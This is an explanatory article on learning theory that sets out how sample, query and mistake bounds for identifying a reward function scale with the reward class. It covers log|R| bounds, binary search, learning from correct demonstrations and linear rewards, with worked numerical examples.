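# How reward-identification bounds scale with the size and complexity of the reward class

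## What a reward-identification bound says

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers what to aim for from evidence about a person's wishes instead of receiving a goal written by a programmer. The evidence might be recordings of an expert driver, judgements that one answer is better than another, or replies to the program's questions. From this evidence, the program infers a reward function, which is a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. A reward-identification bound is a theorem that gives the number of examples sufficient to keep the error below a chosen level. That number grows with the size or richness of the set of reward functions the program started from. Theorists measure richness in several ways, which can give very different results.

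### The setting

The learner begins with a reward class R, the set of |R| candidate reward functions it considers. The true reward, r*, is assumed to be in R, an assumption called realizability. As data come in, the learner eliminates candidates that are inconsistent with the data, and the remaining candidates form the version space.

A reward matters because of what it makes an agent do, so the theory also needs a model of how the agent acts. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. It also has a discount factor γ below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. The states, actions and transitions make up the environment. A policy picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and an optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

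Much recent work replaces the sequence of steps with a single step, in which a model gives one response y to a prompt x and receives the reward r(x, y). In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) note that each token a language model emits could be treated as a separate action, but they find it more useful to treat the whole response as one action, since the reward typically comes only at the end.

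Data come in three main forms. Demonstrations record what an expert did, and inferring a reward from them is inverse reinforcement learning. This needs an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward: perhaps the expert always acts optimally, perhaps the expert merely favours better actions. Pairwise comparisons record which of two responses a person prefers. The standard assumption for them is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, write for prompts and responses as

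P(y preferred to y′ given x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two equally good responses split the votes evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of them, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Direct queries, finally, let the learner choose what to ask, for instance whether a particular response is acceptable or how the person would act in an environment of the learner's own design.

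### Why data never settle the reward completely

Even with infinite data, many rewards fit equally well. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes no probability.

Demonstrations in a single environment leave more of the reward undetermined than that. For an expert who favours better actions with some randomness, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this to the fact that choice probabilities depend only on how the actions in a state compare with one another. A change to the reward that raises the long-run value of all of them equally therefore leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Potential shaping is such a change. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the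 state. Along a path, each state's bonus is added on entry and subtracted on departure, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. Since Φ has one free number per state, an environment with 1,000 states leaves 1,000 numbers that further observation of the same expert there cannot determine. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give this count in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of the rewards that fit perfectly is the logarithm of the expert's own choice probabilities, which only restates the behaviour.

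*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour determine more of the reward than noiseless ones do, though only when the noise has exactly the assumed form. For example, if people prefer one response 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap must be about 1. If their choices were noiseless, they would prefer the higher-reward response every time, and the gap could be any positive number.

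*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) determines how much ambiguity is left about rewards that attach to states if the learner can see the person act in every possible task. Each task consists of an environment and a known task reward, and the person acts optimally for the sum of the task reward and a hidden personal reward. Two hidden rewards are equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every such task. Proposition 1 states that this happens exactly when the two differ by a constant.

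A two-state example shows how changing the task reward can separate some candidate rewards but not others. In state i a person can stay or move to state j, which they cannot leave. Each step gives the reward of the state they land in. Suppose r* is 0 in i and 1 in j, so the person moves to j. Someone with rewards 0 and 0.1 would also move, so this environment alone cannot distinguish the two. Adding a task reward of 0.5 in i does distinguish them. Under r* the totals become 0.5 and 1, and the person still moves. Under the other candidate they become 0.5 and 0.1, and staying is better. No task reward can distinguish r* from a candidate with rewards −0.5 and 0.5, because that candidate is r* minus 0.5 in both states. The gap between the states is always the same under both, and so is the behaviour.

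The general proof uses the same ideas. Adding a constant to the reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policies are best. Conversely, suppose r and r′ differ by something other than a constant, and set the task reward to −r′. The total reward under r′ is then zero in every state, so all policies tie. Under r, some pair of states has unequal totals, so in a stay-or-move environment with those two states, staying in the worse one is strictly suboptimal.

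The simplicity of this result depends on two details. If rewards may depend on the whole transition from s to s′, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, because the cancellation along a path doesn't use the transition probabilities. And adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains. For example, if a traveller's reward is −1 per minute, adding 2 makes it +1, so the traveller gains by taking longer.

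In practice, nobody observes all tasks, but Rolland and colleagues show that observing two experts with the same reward in different environments can be enough to identify that reward up to a constant, provided a matrix built from the transition probabilities has high enough rank. But if part of the state evolves on its own, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward.

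### Three targets

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the reward functions consistent with the data lead to the same behavior. Whether they do depends on what the learner is used for, and theorems with very similar formulas apply to quite different uses.

The most demanding target is recovering r* up to equivalence. Amin and colleagues remove the free constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero, then ask for every other state's reward to within ε. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the entire set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Recovery matters for transfer because, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different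 policies in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues go further, proving that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can be arbitrary wherever the new environment's transitions differ.

Another possible goal is only to act near-optimally under r*. In the framework of Hanneke and colleagues, a fixed model proposes several responses to a prompt, and the learner must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. This criterion doesn't depend on what the learner has inferred about r*. Amin and colleagues give a simple example of how acting well differs from recovering r*. If the same task repeats forever, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, even though r* remains as ambiguous as before.

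The third target is doing as well as the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues require the learner's expected reward to be at most ε below the demonstrator's. This is the same as near-optimal action if the demonstrator is optimal. But when the demonstrator gets only 60% of answers right, a learner that gets 58% right meets the target for ε = 0.02, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything better.

The meaning of a reward-recovery bound depends on how error is measured. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures imitation and reward recovery separately, and its recovery error weights each direction in reward space by how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to it. This weighting is sensible, but a direction with no effect on behaviour gets weight zero, so the error can be tiny while the reward is far off in that direction.

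### What the bound counts

Sample complexity is the number m of passively drawn examples that suffices for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every r* in the class and every distribution the examples might come from. Query complexity counts questions when the learner chooses them, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the only unknown is the lowest quality score, between 0 and 1, at which a reader accepts a response. A learner that picks the scores to ask about can halve the interval each time, so ten questions narrow it to under a thousandth. If scores arrive uniformly at random, comparable precision takes a few thousand examples. Papers don't always use the terms this way. Metelli and colleagues call their count a sample complexity, although their learner queries the expert in states it chooses.

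A mistake bound limits how many times the learner acts badly over any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary picks, but it doesn't limit how many tasks pass between mistakes. Joshi and colleagues first prove that their learner makes at most log |R| mistakes and then convert this into a sample complexity of order (log |R| + log(1/δ))/ε. A sample complexity bound does not always give a mistake bound in return. In the quality-score example, the learner does well on random data, but an adversary who always presents the midpoint of the remaining interval can make it wrong on every task, forever.

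Regret is the total reward lost over T rounds relative to some benchmark. If it grows like √T, the average loss per round falls like 1/√T, and reaching an average of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, so a bound proportional to T can be trivial.

### Reading one bound, and when it is vacuous

Many of the results have roughly this shape:

m ≥ C · (complexity + log(1/δ)) / ε.

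Given at least m examples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of examples. C is a numerical constant, which papers often hide in O(·) notation. "Complexity" is the theorem's measure of the reward class, such as log |R|, the number of features, or some notion of dimension.

With C = 1, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a complexity of 20, which is about the natural logarithm of 485 million candidates, the formula gives (20 + 4.6)/0.05, or 492 examples. Halving ε doubles that number. Cutting δ to one in a million, for much greater confidence, raises it from 492 to only 676. Doubling the number of candidates adds 14 examples.

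The 1/ε rate assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is in the class. Without that assumption, the standard rate is 1/ε², as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. At ε = 0.05 this is 20 times larger, and the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best candidate in the class.

A bound is vacuous if it is true but guarantees nothing useful. Solving the formula for the error shows when this happens. With m examples, the bound on the error is C · (complexity + log(1/δ))/m. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous when m is at most C · (complexity + log(1/δ)), which is true for every m if the complexity is infinite. A bound is also vacuous in practice if it requires more examples or queries than anyone could supply, or allows more mistakes than the number of tasks the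 agent will ever face.

Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of log |R| as a parameter count. If a reward model has N parameters of 32 bits each, log |R| is at most 32N bits, or 32 billion bits for a billion parameters. With C = 1 and a million demonstrations, the formula bounds the error rate at 32,000, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would take 320 billion demonstrations. The reward model might still do well with a million, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

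Whether a bound is vacuous depends on how complexity is measured as well as on the problem. Joshi and colleagues describe a class of only two rewards for which the usual guarantee for likelihood maximisation is vacuous, because it depends on the number of candidate policies. One of the rewards accepts two answers to each prompt, and infinitely many policies mix the two. Counting rewards instead gives a complexity of one bit, and a different learning rule achieves the corresponding bound. A bound that assumes realizability does not apply if r* is not in R, even if its value is not vacuous.

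### Upper and lower bounds

The last few paragraphs covered upper bounds, which show that some method succeeds with a given number of examples. A lower bound shows that every method has some true reward and data distribution on which it fails if it gets fewer than a certain number of examples.

For yes/no labels, the upper bound matches the known lower bounds up to a constant factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, quotes a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. With d = 1,001 and ε = 0.05, every method needs at least 625 examples in the worst case. Hanneke proves the matching upper bound, which has the generic form above with d as the complexity.

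An upper bound too large to be useful may reflect a hard problem or only a crude proof, so showing that rewards are hard to learn requires a lower bound. Metelli and colleagues prove one for their recovery target. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, it is of order H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε². For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 4 billion queries, before an unstated constant. Their uniform-sampling method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case without an easier target or a smaller reward class. In other settings, the worst-case difficulty is still an open question. For rewards built from d features, Amin and colleagues prove an upper bound on mistakes of order d² log(d/ε) and a lower bound of order d log(1/ε), which for 100 features leaves a gap of more than a hundredfold even before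 constants.

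## Finite reward classes and bounds logarithmic in their size

The simplest bounds apply when the reward class R is finite, and they depend on its size only through log |R|. Two different arguments produce the logarithm, one for a learner that chooses its own questions and one for a learner that is given examples it doesn't choose.

### Halving the version space

Suppose a learner has 1,024 candidate rewards and can ask yes/no questions, such as whether a particular response is acceptable. Each candidate implies an answer to every question. If exactly half of the candidates imply yes, either reply eliminates 512 of them. A second even split eliminates 256 more, and after ten such questions only r* remains. With even splits, identifying r* takes log₂ |R| questions, so doubling the number of candidates adds one question, and a million candidates require 20.

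A learner needs at least log₂ |R| / log₂ b questions to guarantee that it identifies r*, where b is the number of possible answers to each question. After T questions, the learner has received one of at most b^T sequences of answers, and it names one candidate for each sequence. If b^T is smaller than |R|, there is some candidate it never names, and it fails whenever that candidate is r*. For 1,024 candidates, the minimum is ten yes/no questions, or five questions with four possible answers each.

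Choosing questions at random barely reduces the number needed. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives a lower bound of log₂ |R| − 1 questions for randomized learners that succeed with probability at least 3/4. For example, nine yes/no questions have only 512 possible sequences of answers, so a learner facing 1,024 equally likely candidates is right at most half the time.

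### When a question removes only one candidate

Now suppose that each of the 1,024 rewards accepts exactly one response, a different one for each reward, and that the learner can only ask whether a given response is acceptable. A yes identifies r*, but a no rules out only one reward, so the learner needs 1,023 questions in the worst case and about 512 on average if r* is drawn at random. The first question yields about 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no.

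Identifying the correct candidate among 1,024 takes at most 1,023 questions. As Nowak (2009) notes in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, if no two candidates agree on every question, some question always removes at least one remaining candidate.

The same list needs only ten questions if the learner may also ask whether the acceptable response is among the first 512. So the number of candidates doesn't decide between 10 and 1,023. What decides is whether the class and the available questions together have the following property: for every possible set of survivors, some question splits it so that either answer removes at least a fixed fraction β. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, call the fraction in the smaller part the split constant of the question. After m questions at most |R|(1 − β)^m candidates survive, so the learner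 needs at most

log |R| / −log(1 − β)

questions. For 1,024 candidates this is 10 when β = 1/2 and 31 when β = 1/5. In the class where each reward accepts one response, β is 1/1,024 at the start and the formula gives about 7,100, which is worse than the trivial limit of 1,023.

The extended teaching dimension gives both upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) defines it as the smallest number t such that, for any conceivable pattern of answers, some t questions leave at most one candidate that fits. Every learner needs at least t questions in the worst case, because under the worst pattern of answers, fewer than t questions always leave at least two candidates that fit. When each reward accepts one response, the worst pattern is "no" to every question, and t = 1,023. For the quality-score thresholds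 of the previous section, t is only 2, because the threshold is determined once one score is rejected and the next score up is accepted.

*A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) states Hegedűs's 1995 theorem about the extended teaching dimension, t. Every learner needs at least on the order of max(t, log |R|) questions, and some learner needs only on the order of (t / log t) · log |R|. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* gives an explicit upper bound of t + (t / log₂ t) · log₂ |R|. For 1,024 candidates, this bound is 22 questions for thresholds and 2,046 when each reward accepts one response, while the true values are 10 and 1,023. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) connects the extended teaching dimension to the star number, which is also large when each reward accepts one response.

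Checking the splitting property directly means examining every subset of R, so theorists look for conditions that are easier to verify. Nowak calls two questions neighbours if at most q candidates give them different answers, and he requires a path of neighbours between any two questions. He also requires a probability distribution over questions under which no candidate's answers are too heavily yes or too heavily no. If most remaining candidates give the answer yes to one question and no to another, at most q of their answers change at each step along the path between the two. Some question on the path must therefore split the candidates almost evenly, unless so few remain that removing one is already good progress. With q = 1 and perfect balance, Nowak's theorem bounds the number of questions at 18 for 1,024 candidates.

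This condition can be much too strict. Mussmann and Liang study four problems in which q is at least √|R|/2, including that of finding which line separates the corners of a polygon into two groups. For a million candidates, Nowak's theorem gives an upper bound of about 6,900 questions. Mussmann and Liang require only that some question can split any group of candidates for which two neighbouring questions have different answers, which lowers the bound for the polygon problem to 62.

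### Generalized binary search for rewards

In generalized binary search, the learner always asks the question that splits the remaining candidate rewards most evenly. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to an expert acting in a known environment. The learner picks a state, and the expert names an action to take there. The expert sometimes makes mistakes, so the learner can't safely discard a candidate after one contrary answer.

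Nowak's simplest remedy for mistakes is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. For a search that needs 18 questions, an expert who errs 10% of the time and 95% confidence, his bound asks for 37 repetitions of each, or 666 answers in all. It also assumes that errors are independent, and repetition is useless with someone who makes the same mistake every time. Melo and Lopes use weights instead:

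1. For each candidate reward, the learner solves the environment and records the optimal action in every state.
2. It groups together states that no candidate distinguishes, so that it has to consider only one state per group.
3. It gives each candidate a starting weight, its prior probability.
4. In each group it takes every action in turn, adds up the weight of the candidates that recommend the action, and subtracts the weight of the others. The largest total measures agreement. It is 1 if all candidates recommend the same action and 0 if the leading action has half the weight.
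5. It asks about the state with the least agreement. There is one exception. If only one candidate distinguishes two groups, and both show more agreement than the minimum but on different actions, the learner flips a coin and asks about one of those two.
6. It multiplies the weight of each candidate that recommends the expert's action by a number γ̂, multiplies the other weights by a smaller number β̂, and rescales so that the weights sum to 1.
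7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 and finally returns the candidate with the largest weight.

The theorem bounds the probability of returning a wrong candidate after t questions by |R|(1 − λ)^t. For failure probability δ it is therefore enough that

t ≥ (1/λ) · ln(|R|/δ).

The rate λ depends on how often the expert errs and on a coherence parameter c*, which measures how well some mixture of states balances the candidates' recommendations. The result requires each candidate to have a single optimal action in each state, the groups of states to form a connected network in which only one candidate distinguishes each linked pair, and the learner to overestimate the expert's error rate.

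Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, the learner assumes an error rate of 25%, and c* is at most 1/2. Then λ = 0.1, and 500 candidates with δ = 0.05 need 93 questions. The counting limit for an expert who never errs is nine questions. If the learner instead assumes the correct rate of 10%, the formula gives λ = 0 and the bound is vacuous for every t.

Melo and Lopes ran their experiments with exactly the correct error rate, and in environments where states often have several optimal actions, so the theorem does not account for their good results. Each of 200 trials started from 500 random candidate rewards, always including the true one, and the expert erred 10% of the time. In a driving simulator with 16,875 states and five actions, the learner identified the true reward after about ten questions. In a maze with only 900 states, it needed about 20. Melo and Lopes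 suggest that the maze was harder because its reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. The other candidates were similarly sparse, and many probably had the same optimal actions across much of the maze. A rival method that chose states by the entropy of the candidates' votes did about as well, but fell behind as the number of actions grew.

These experiments began with only 500 candidates. Without that restriction, every assignment of actions to states is the optimal policy for some reward, so 900 states and four actions give 4^900 candidates. Melo and Lopes point out that their network condition fails here and that choosing questions cleverly offers almost no advantage. The cause is the size of the class. Each question splits the remaining candidates into four equal parts, which is the best possible split, but log₂ |R| is 1,800 bits and each answer supplies only two, so the learner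 has to ask about all 900 states.

The method treats rewards with the same optimal actions in every state as one candidate, so even a successful search finds only the expert's behaviour in this environment. It does not resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping or the other sources.

### The union bound for random examples

The bound is also logarithmic when the learner can't choose its questions, but the argument is different. Suppose each example is a random response with its correct yes/no label, and call a candidate bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of responses. A given bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

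The learner fails only if some bad candidate survives. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. There are fewer than |R| bad candidates, so the probability of failure is at most |R| · e^(−εm). Setting this to δ and solving for m gives

m = (ln |R| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,024 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs 231 examples, after which it can pick any surviving candidate. Each candidate adds one term to the sum, but each example shrinks every bad candidate's chance of survival by a constant factor, so doubling the list requires few extra examples.

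This guarantee concerns labelling, and accurate labelling may be no help in choosing a response. In the earlier class, each of 1,024 rewards accepts one response. Suppose the examples are uniformly random responses. Any two candidates disagree on only two responses, so every candidate has an error rate of at most 0.2% before the learner has seen any data. The union bound holds and is easy to satisfy here, but a learner asked to produce an acceptable response has no idea which one to give.

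The argument also requires that random examples expose bad candidates, which demonstrations may not do. An expert shows only acceptable responses, so a reward that accepts everything is consistent with any number of demonstrations.

### Learning from correct demonstrations

Joshi and colleagues obtain their logarithmic bound despite this. In their setting, each prompt may have millions of correct answers, the demonstrator gives one of them, and the learner must produce a correct answer to a new prompt.

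The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. If the demonstrator is optimal and belongs to a small class of policies Π, the error is at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m. Assuming a small reward class is weaker, because it restricts which answers are correct but leaves the demonstrator free to choose among them. Under this weaker assumption, the error of maximum likelihood can exceed this bound. In the two-reward class of the previous section, suppose r* accepts only answer A and the other candidate accepts both A and B. All the demonstrations show A, which is consistent with both candidates. A policy that answers A on the prompts in the data and B on all others attains the maximum likelihood. If the prompts are so varied that most new ones do not appear in the data, this policy is wrong on most new prompts.

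Maximum likelihood also fails when the policy class contains just one policy per reward, which picks uniformly among the answers that the reward accepts. Suppose a single prompt has 200 possible answers, r* accepts 101 of them, a rival reward accepts 100, and the two sets share one answer. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, the rival's policy assigns it probability 1/100 and the policy for r* assigns it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival's policy, which answers correctly only 1% of the time, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

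Majority voting also fails, although it makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes when each input has one correct label. Joshi and colleagues construct a class in which r* accepts only answer 1, while every other candidate accepts answer 0 on every prompt and answer 1 on nearly every prompt. On each prompt, a different pair of these other candidates rejects answer 1. Answer 0 then gets every vote but one and answer 1 gets every vote but two, so the majority wrongly chooses 0. The demonstration eliminates only the two candidates that rejected answer 1, and the same thing happens on the next prompt. With 1,024 candidates, majority voting can make 511 mistakes.

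Their own learner changes the voting weights. Every candidate starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. After seeing the demonstration it applies three rules:

- A candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to weight 0.
- A candidate that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's answer doubles in weight.
- A candidate that accepts both keeps its weight.

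The doubling limits the learner's mistakes even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. The candidates that accept its answer have at least as much total weight as those that accept the demonstrated one. So the candidates that accept only the demonstrated answer weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's. The first group's weight doubles and the second's drops to zero, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂ |R|. For 1,024 candidates the limit is ten mistakes, and in the class where majority voting fails, the learner makes at most two.

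To turn this into a guarantee for random prompts, the learner goes through the m demonstrations once, saves the policy it had at each step, and answers each new prompt with a randomly chosen saved policy. If the demonstrator is optimal, the error is at most (16 log |R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m. With base-2 logarithms, 1,024 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 5,000 demonstrations. That is over 20 times the 231 labelled examples above, and much of the difference comes from the constants in the proof. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which matters for essays or proofs, where a change of wording makes a new answer.

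The learner's guarantee covers every candidate reward consistent with the demonstrations at once, but the learner doesn't identify the true one. It also has to store one weight per candidate, which is easy for 1,024 candidates. If log |R| is 300 bits, though, it needs 2^300 weights, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and log |R| is far larger for a class of transformer reward models. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version of the learner as an open problem.

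### Imperfect demonstrators

If the demonstrator sometimes gives wrong answers, dropping a candidate to zero could eliminate r*. The learner then uses a gentler update, which lowers a candidate's weight according to how far the demonstration falls short under that candidate. Let Δ be the gap between the demonstrator's average reward and the best achievable. Up to constants, the number of demonstrations becomes

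(log |R| + log(1/δ)) · (1/ε + Δ/ε²).

This is 1 + Δ/ε times the number of demonstrations needed with an optimal demonstrator. If the demonstrator is right 60% of the time and perfect accuracy is possible, Δ is 0.4. Coming within 5 percentage points of the demonstrator then takes 9 times as many demonstrations, and coming within 1 point takes 41 times as many.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner giving one response can't avoid the 1/ε² term in general. For example, suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, only one of them correct, and the demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time. A learner that guesses is right 50% of the time, so to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, it has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. Detecting such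 a small bias takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, which here means thousands.

### The matching lower bound

Chakraborty and Ma also show that log |R| is the right dependence when the demonstrator is optimal. For example, with 1,024 candidates, their construction has ten rare prompts with two possible answers each, and each of the 2^10 ways of choosing the correct answers is one candidate. Each rare prompt appears with probability 1/(2m), and the rest of the time the learner gets a common prompt whose answer is already known.

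A given rare prompt is absent from the m demonstrations with probability at least 1/2. The learner then has no information about its answer, since the answers to the other prompts are unrelated, and a guess is wrong half the time. If m is at least ten, the expected error is at least 10 × 1/(2m) × 1/2 × 1/2, or 10/(8m). Since log₂ |R| = 10, no method can improve on order log |R|/m for this class.

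The upper and lower bounds have the same form, but their constants differ greatly. For 1,024 candidates, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is 46 demonstrations and the upper bound of Joshi and colleagues is about 50,000. The lower bound also applies only to the hardest classes of a given size. If every prompt has an answer that is correct under all 1,024 candidates, the learner can give that answer and needs no demonstrations.

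### Several responses per prompt

Many systems offer several responses and count as successful if at least one is good. With k responses and an optimal demonstrator, Joshi and colleagues reduce the mistake bound from log₂ |R| to the logarithm of |R| in base k + 1. For 1,024 candidate rewards, the bound is ten mistakes with one response, five with three, and two with 31. The learner picks its responses one at a time. For each pick, it considers only the candidates that none of its earlier picks satisfy, and chooses the answer accepted by the largest total weight of them.

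Chakraborty and Ma find a larger benefit when the demonstrator is imperfect. With two or more responses, the number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε however poor the demonstrator is. In the example with the 52% demonstrator, the learner can return both answers and be certain that one is correct, so it no longer has to detect the bias. Their bound is

(3 log |R| / log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1) / ε.

For 1,024 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 897 demonstrations with two responses and 417 with 32. Most of the reduction comes from the second response, which removes the 1/ε² term. The next 30 only cut the number of demonstrations by about half.

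The comparison favours the learner because it counts the best of the learner's k responses against a single response from the demonstrator. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a learner allowed four responses gets full marks without any data by giving each option once. Someone must still pick out the good response, and Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much worse the result would be if that choice were unreliable.

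Part of the gain also depends on evaluating the learner under one fixed reward. If a single policy must match the demonstrator under every candidate reward, the bound still grows as 1/ε, but the division by log k can disappear. When ε is small compared with 1/k, some classes require the full log |R|, regardless of how many responses the learner gives.

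## Linear rewards and bounds in the number of features

The bounds in log |R| are vacuous when the list of candidates is infinite, as it is for almost any reward model whose parameters vary continuously. The simplest such model is a weighted sum of d known features:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

For a driving program, the features of a state might be the car's speed, whether it is on the road and its distance from the car ahead. The learner can compute every feature in every state, so only the weights are unknown. A reward with a separate value for each of S states is also linear. It has one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so d = S.

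### A grid of weights

Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the features in any state add up to at most 1. Changing every weight by at most ε then changes the reward of every state by at most ε. So the learner can round each weight to one of 1/ε values spaced 2ε apart without changing any reward by more than ε. With d features, the rounded weights form a grid of (1/ε)^d points.

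The size of this grid is an upper bound on the covering number of the class, the smallest number of functions such that every member is within ε of one of them. Its logarithm, d·log(1/ε), replaces log |R|. At ε = 0.01, ten features give 100^10 grid points, whose natural logarithm is about 46, and 1,000 features give a logarithm of about 4,605. With one feature per state, no smaller set covers the class, because the possible weights fill a cube with sides of length 2, each function covers a cube with sides of length 2ε, and covering the large cube takes at least (1/ε)^d small ones.

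The union bound of the previous section still applies if the learner discards only candidates that miss an observed reward by more than ε. This rule always keeps the grid point nearest to r*, whereas requiring exact agreement could eliminate the whole grid, since r* may lie between grid points. Suppose the learner observes the true reward of randomly drawn states, and call a candidate bad if it is off by more than 0.01 on more than 5% of states. For δ = 0.01, the learner needs (46 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,013, examples with ten features and about 92,000 with 1,000.

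The scale of the features matters a little. If every feature can be as large as 1, the d rounding errors can add up, so the grid has to be d times finer and the logarithm becomes d·log(d/ε). For 1,000 features, that raises the logarithm from 4,605 to 11,513.

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) put the finite and continuous cases into one formula. They generate the candidate rewards from value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state, and count how many value functions are needed to cover the rest. The logarithm of that number is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, because a finite list covers itself, and also at most a term of order S·log(H/ε), where H is the number of steps per episode. This logarithm can be much smaller than either bound if the value functions lie in a low-dimensional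 space.

### Tasks the learner designs

Amin and colleagues study a setting that adds a known task reward to the person's hidden reward r*. They show that a learner that can design the tasks needs only order log(1/ε) demonstrations to find r* to within ε in every state. This bound does not depend on the number of states.

The learner uses the same environment for every demonstration. In each state the person can stay forever or move to a reference state, which has reward zero and no exit. The learner adds a task reward u(s) to the true reward r*(s) of each state s. The person stays if r*(s) + u(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, which reveals whether r*(s) is above or below −u(s). The learner sets −u(s) to the midpoint of the interval known to contain r*(s), so each demonstration halves the interval for every state. Rewards start out between −1 and 1, so after seven demonstrations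 the midpoint is within 1/128 of the true reward in every state, regardless of the number of states.

The bound does not depend on the number of features because each demonstration supplies more bits as that number grows. For 1,000 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the grid has 100^1,000 points, so identifying one takes 6,644 bits. Each demonstration is a whole policy, with one yes/no choice for each of the 1,000 states, so it supplies up to 1,000 bits. By the counting argument of the previous section, at least 6.6 demonstrations are needed, and the parallel search uses 7. If the person could show only one state's choice at a time, the same search would take 7,000 demonstrations.

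*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner free to set the transition probabilities can do nearly as well without task rewards. Behaviour then doesn't reveal the units of the reward, so Amin and Singh rescale it to 0 in the worst state and 1 in the best. The learner first finds the best state by a knockout tournament. In each experiment, it pairs up the remaining states and lets the person choose between the two in each pair, which halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. If the person is indifferent at α, the state's reward is 1 − α. The learner finds this α by binary search in all states at once. For 1,024 states and ε = 0.01,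 the procedure takes 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 experiments.

### Tasks the learner does not choose

A household robot or a driving program cannot choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also study a setting where an adversary picks the tasks and the learner's mistakes are counted. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If that policy is more than ε worse than the best one, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. Otherwise the learner gets no demonstration.

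For linear rewards, a policy's value depends only on x, its vector of discounted average features. This value is (w* + u)·x, where w* is the vector of true weights and u is the vector of task-reward weights. Amin and colleagues scale x so that the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains w*. The learner acts as if the ellipsoid's centre c were w*.

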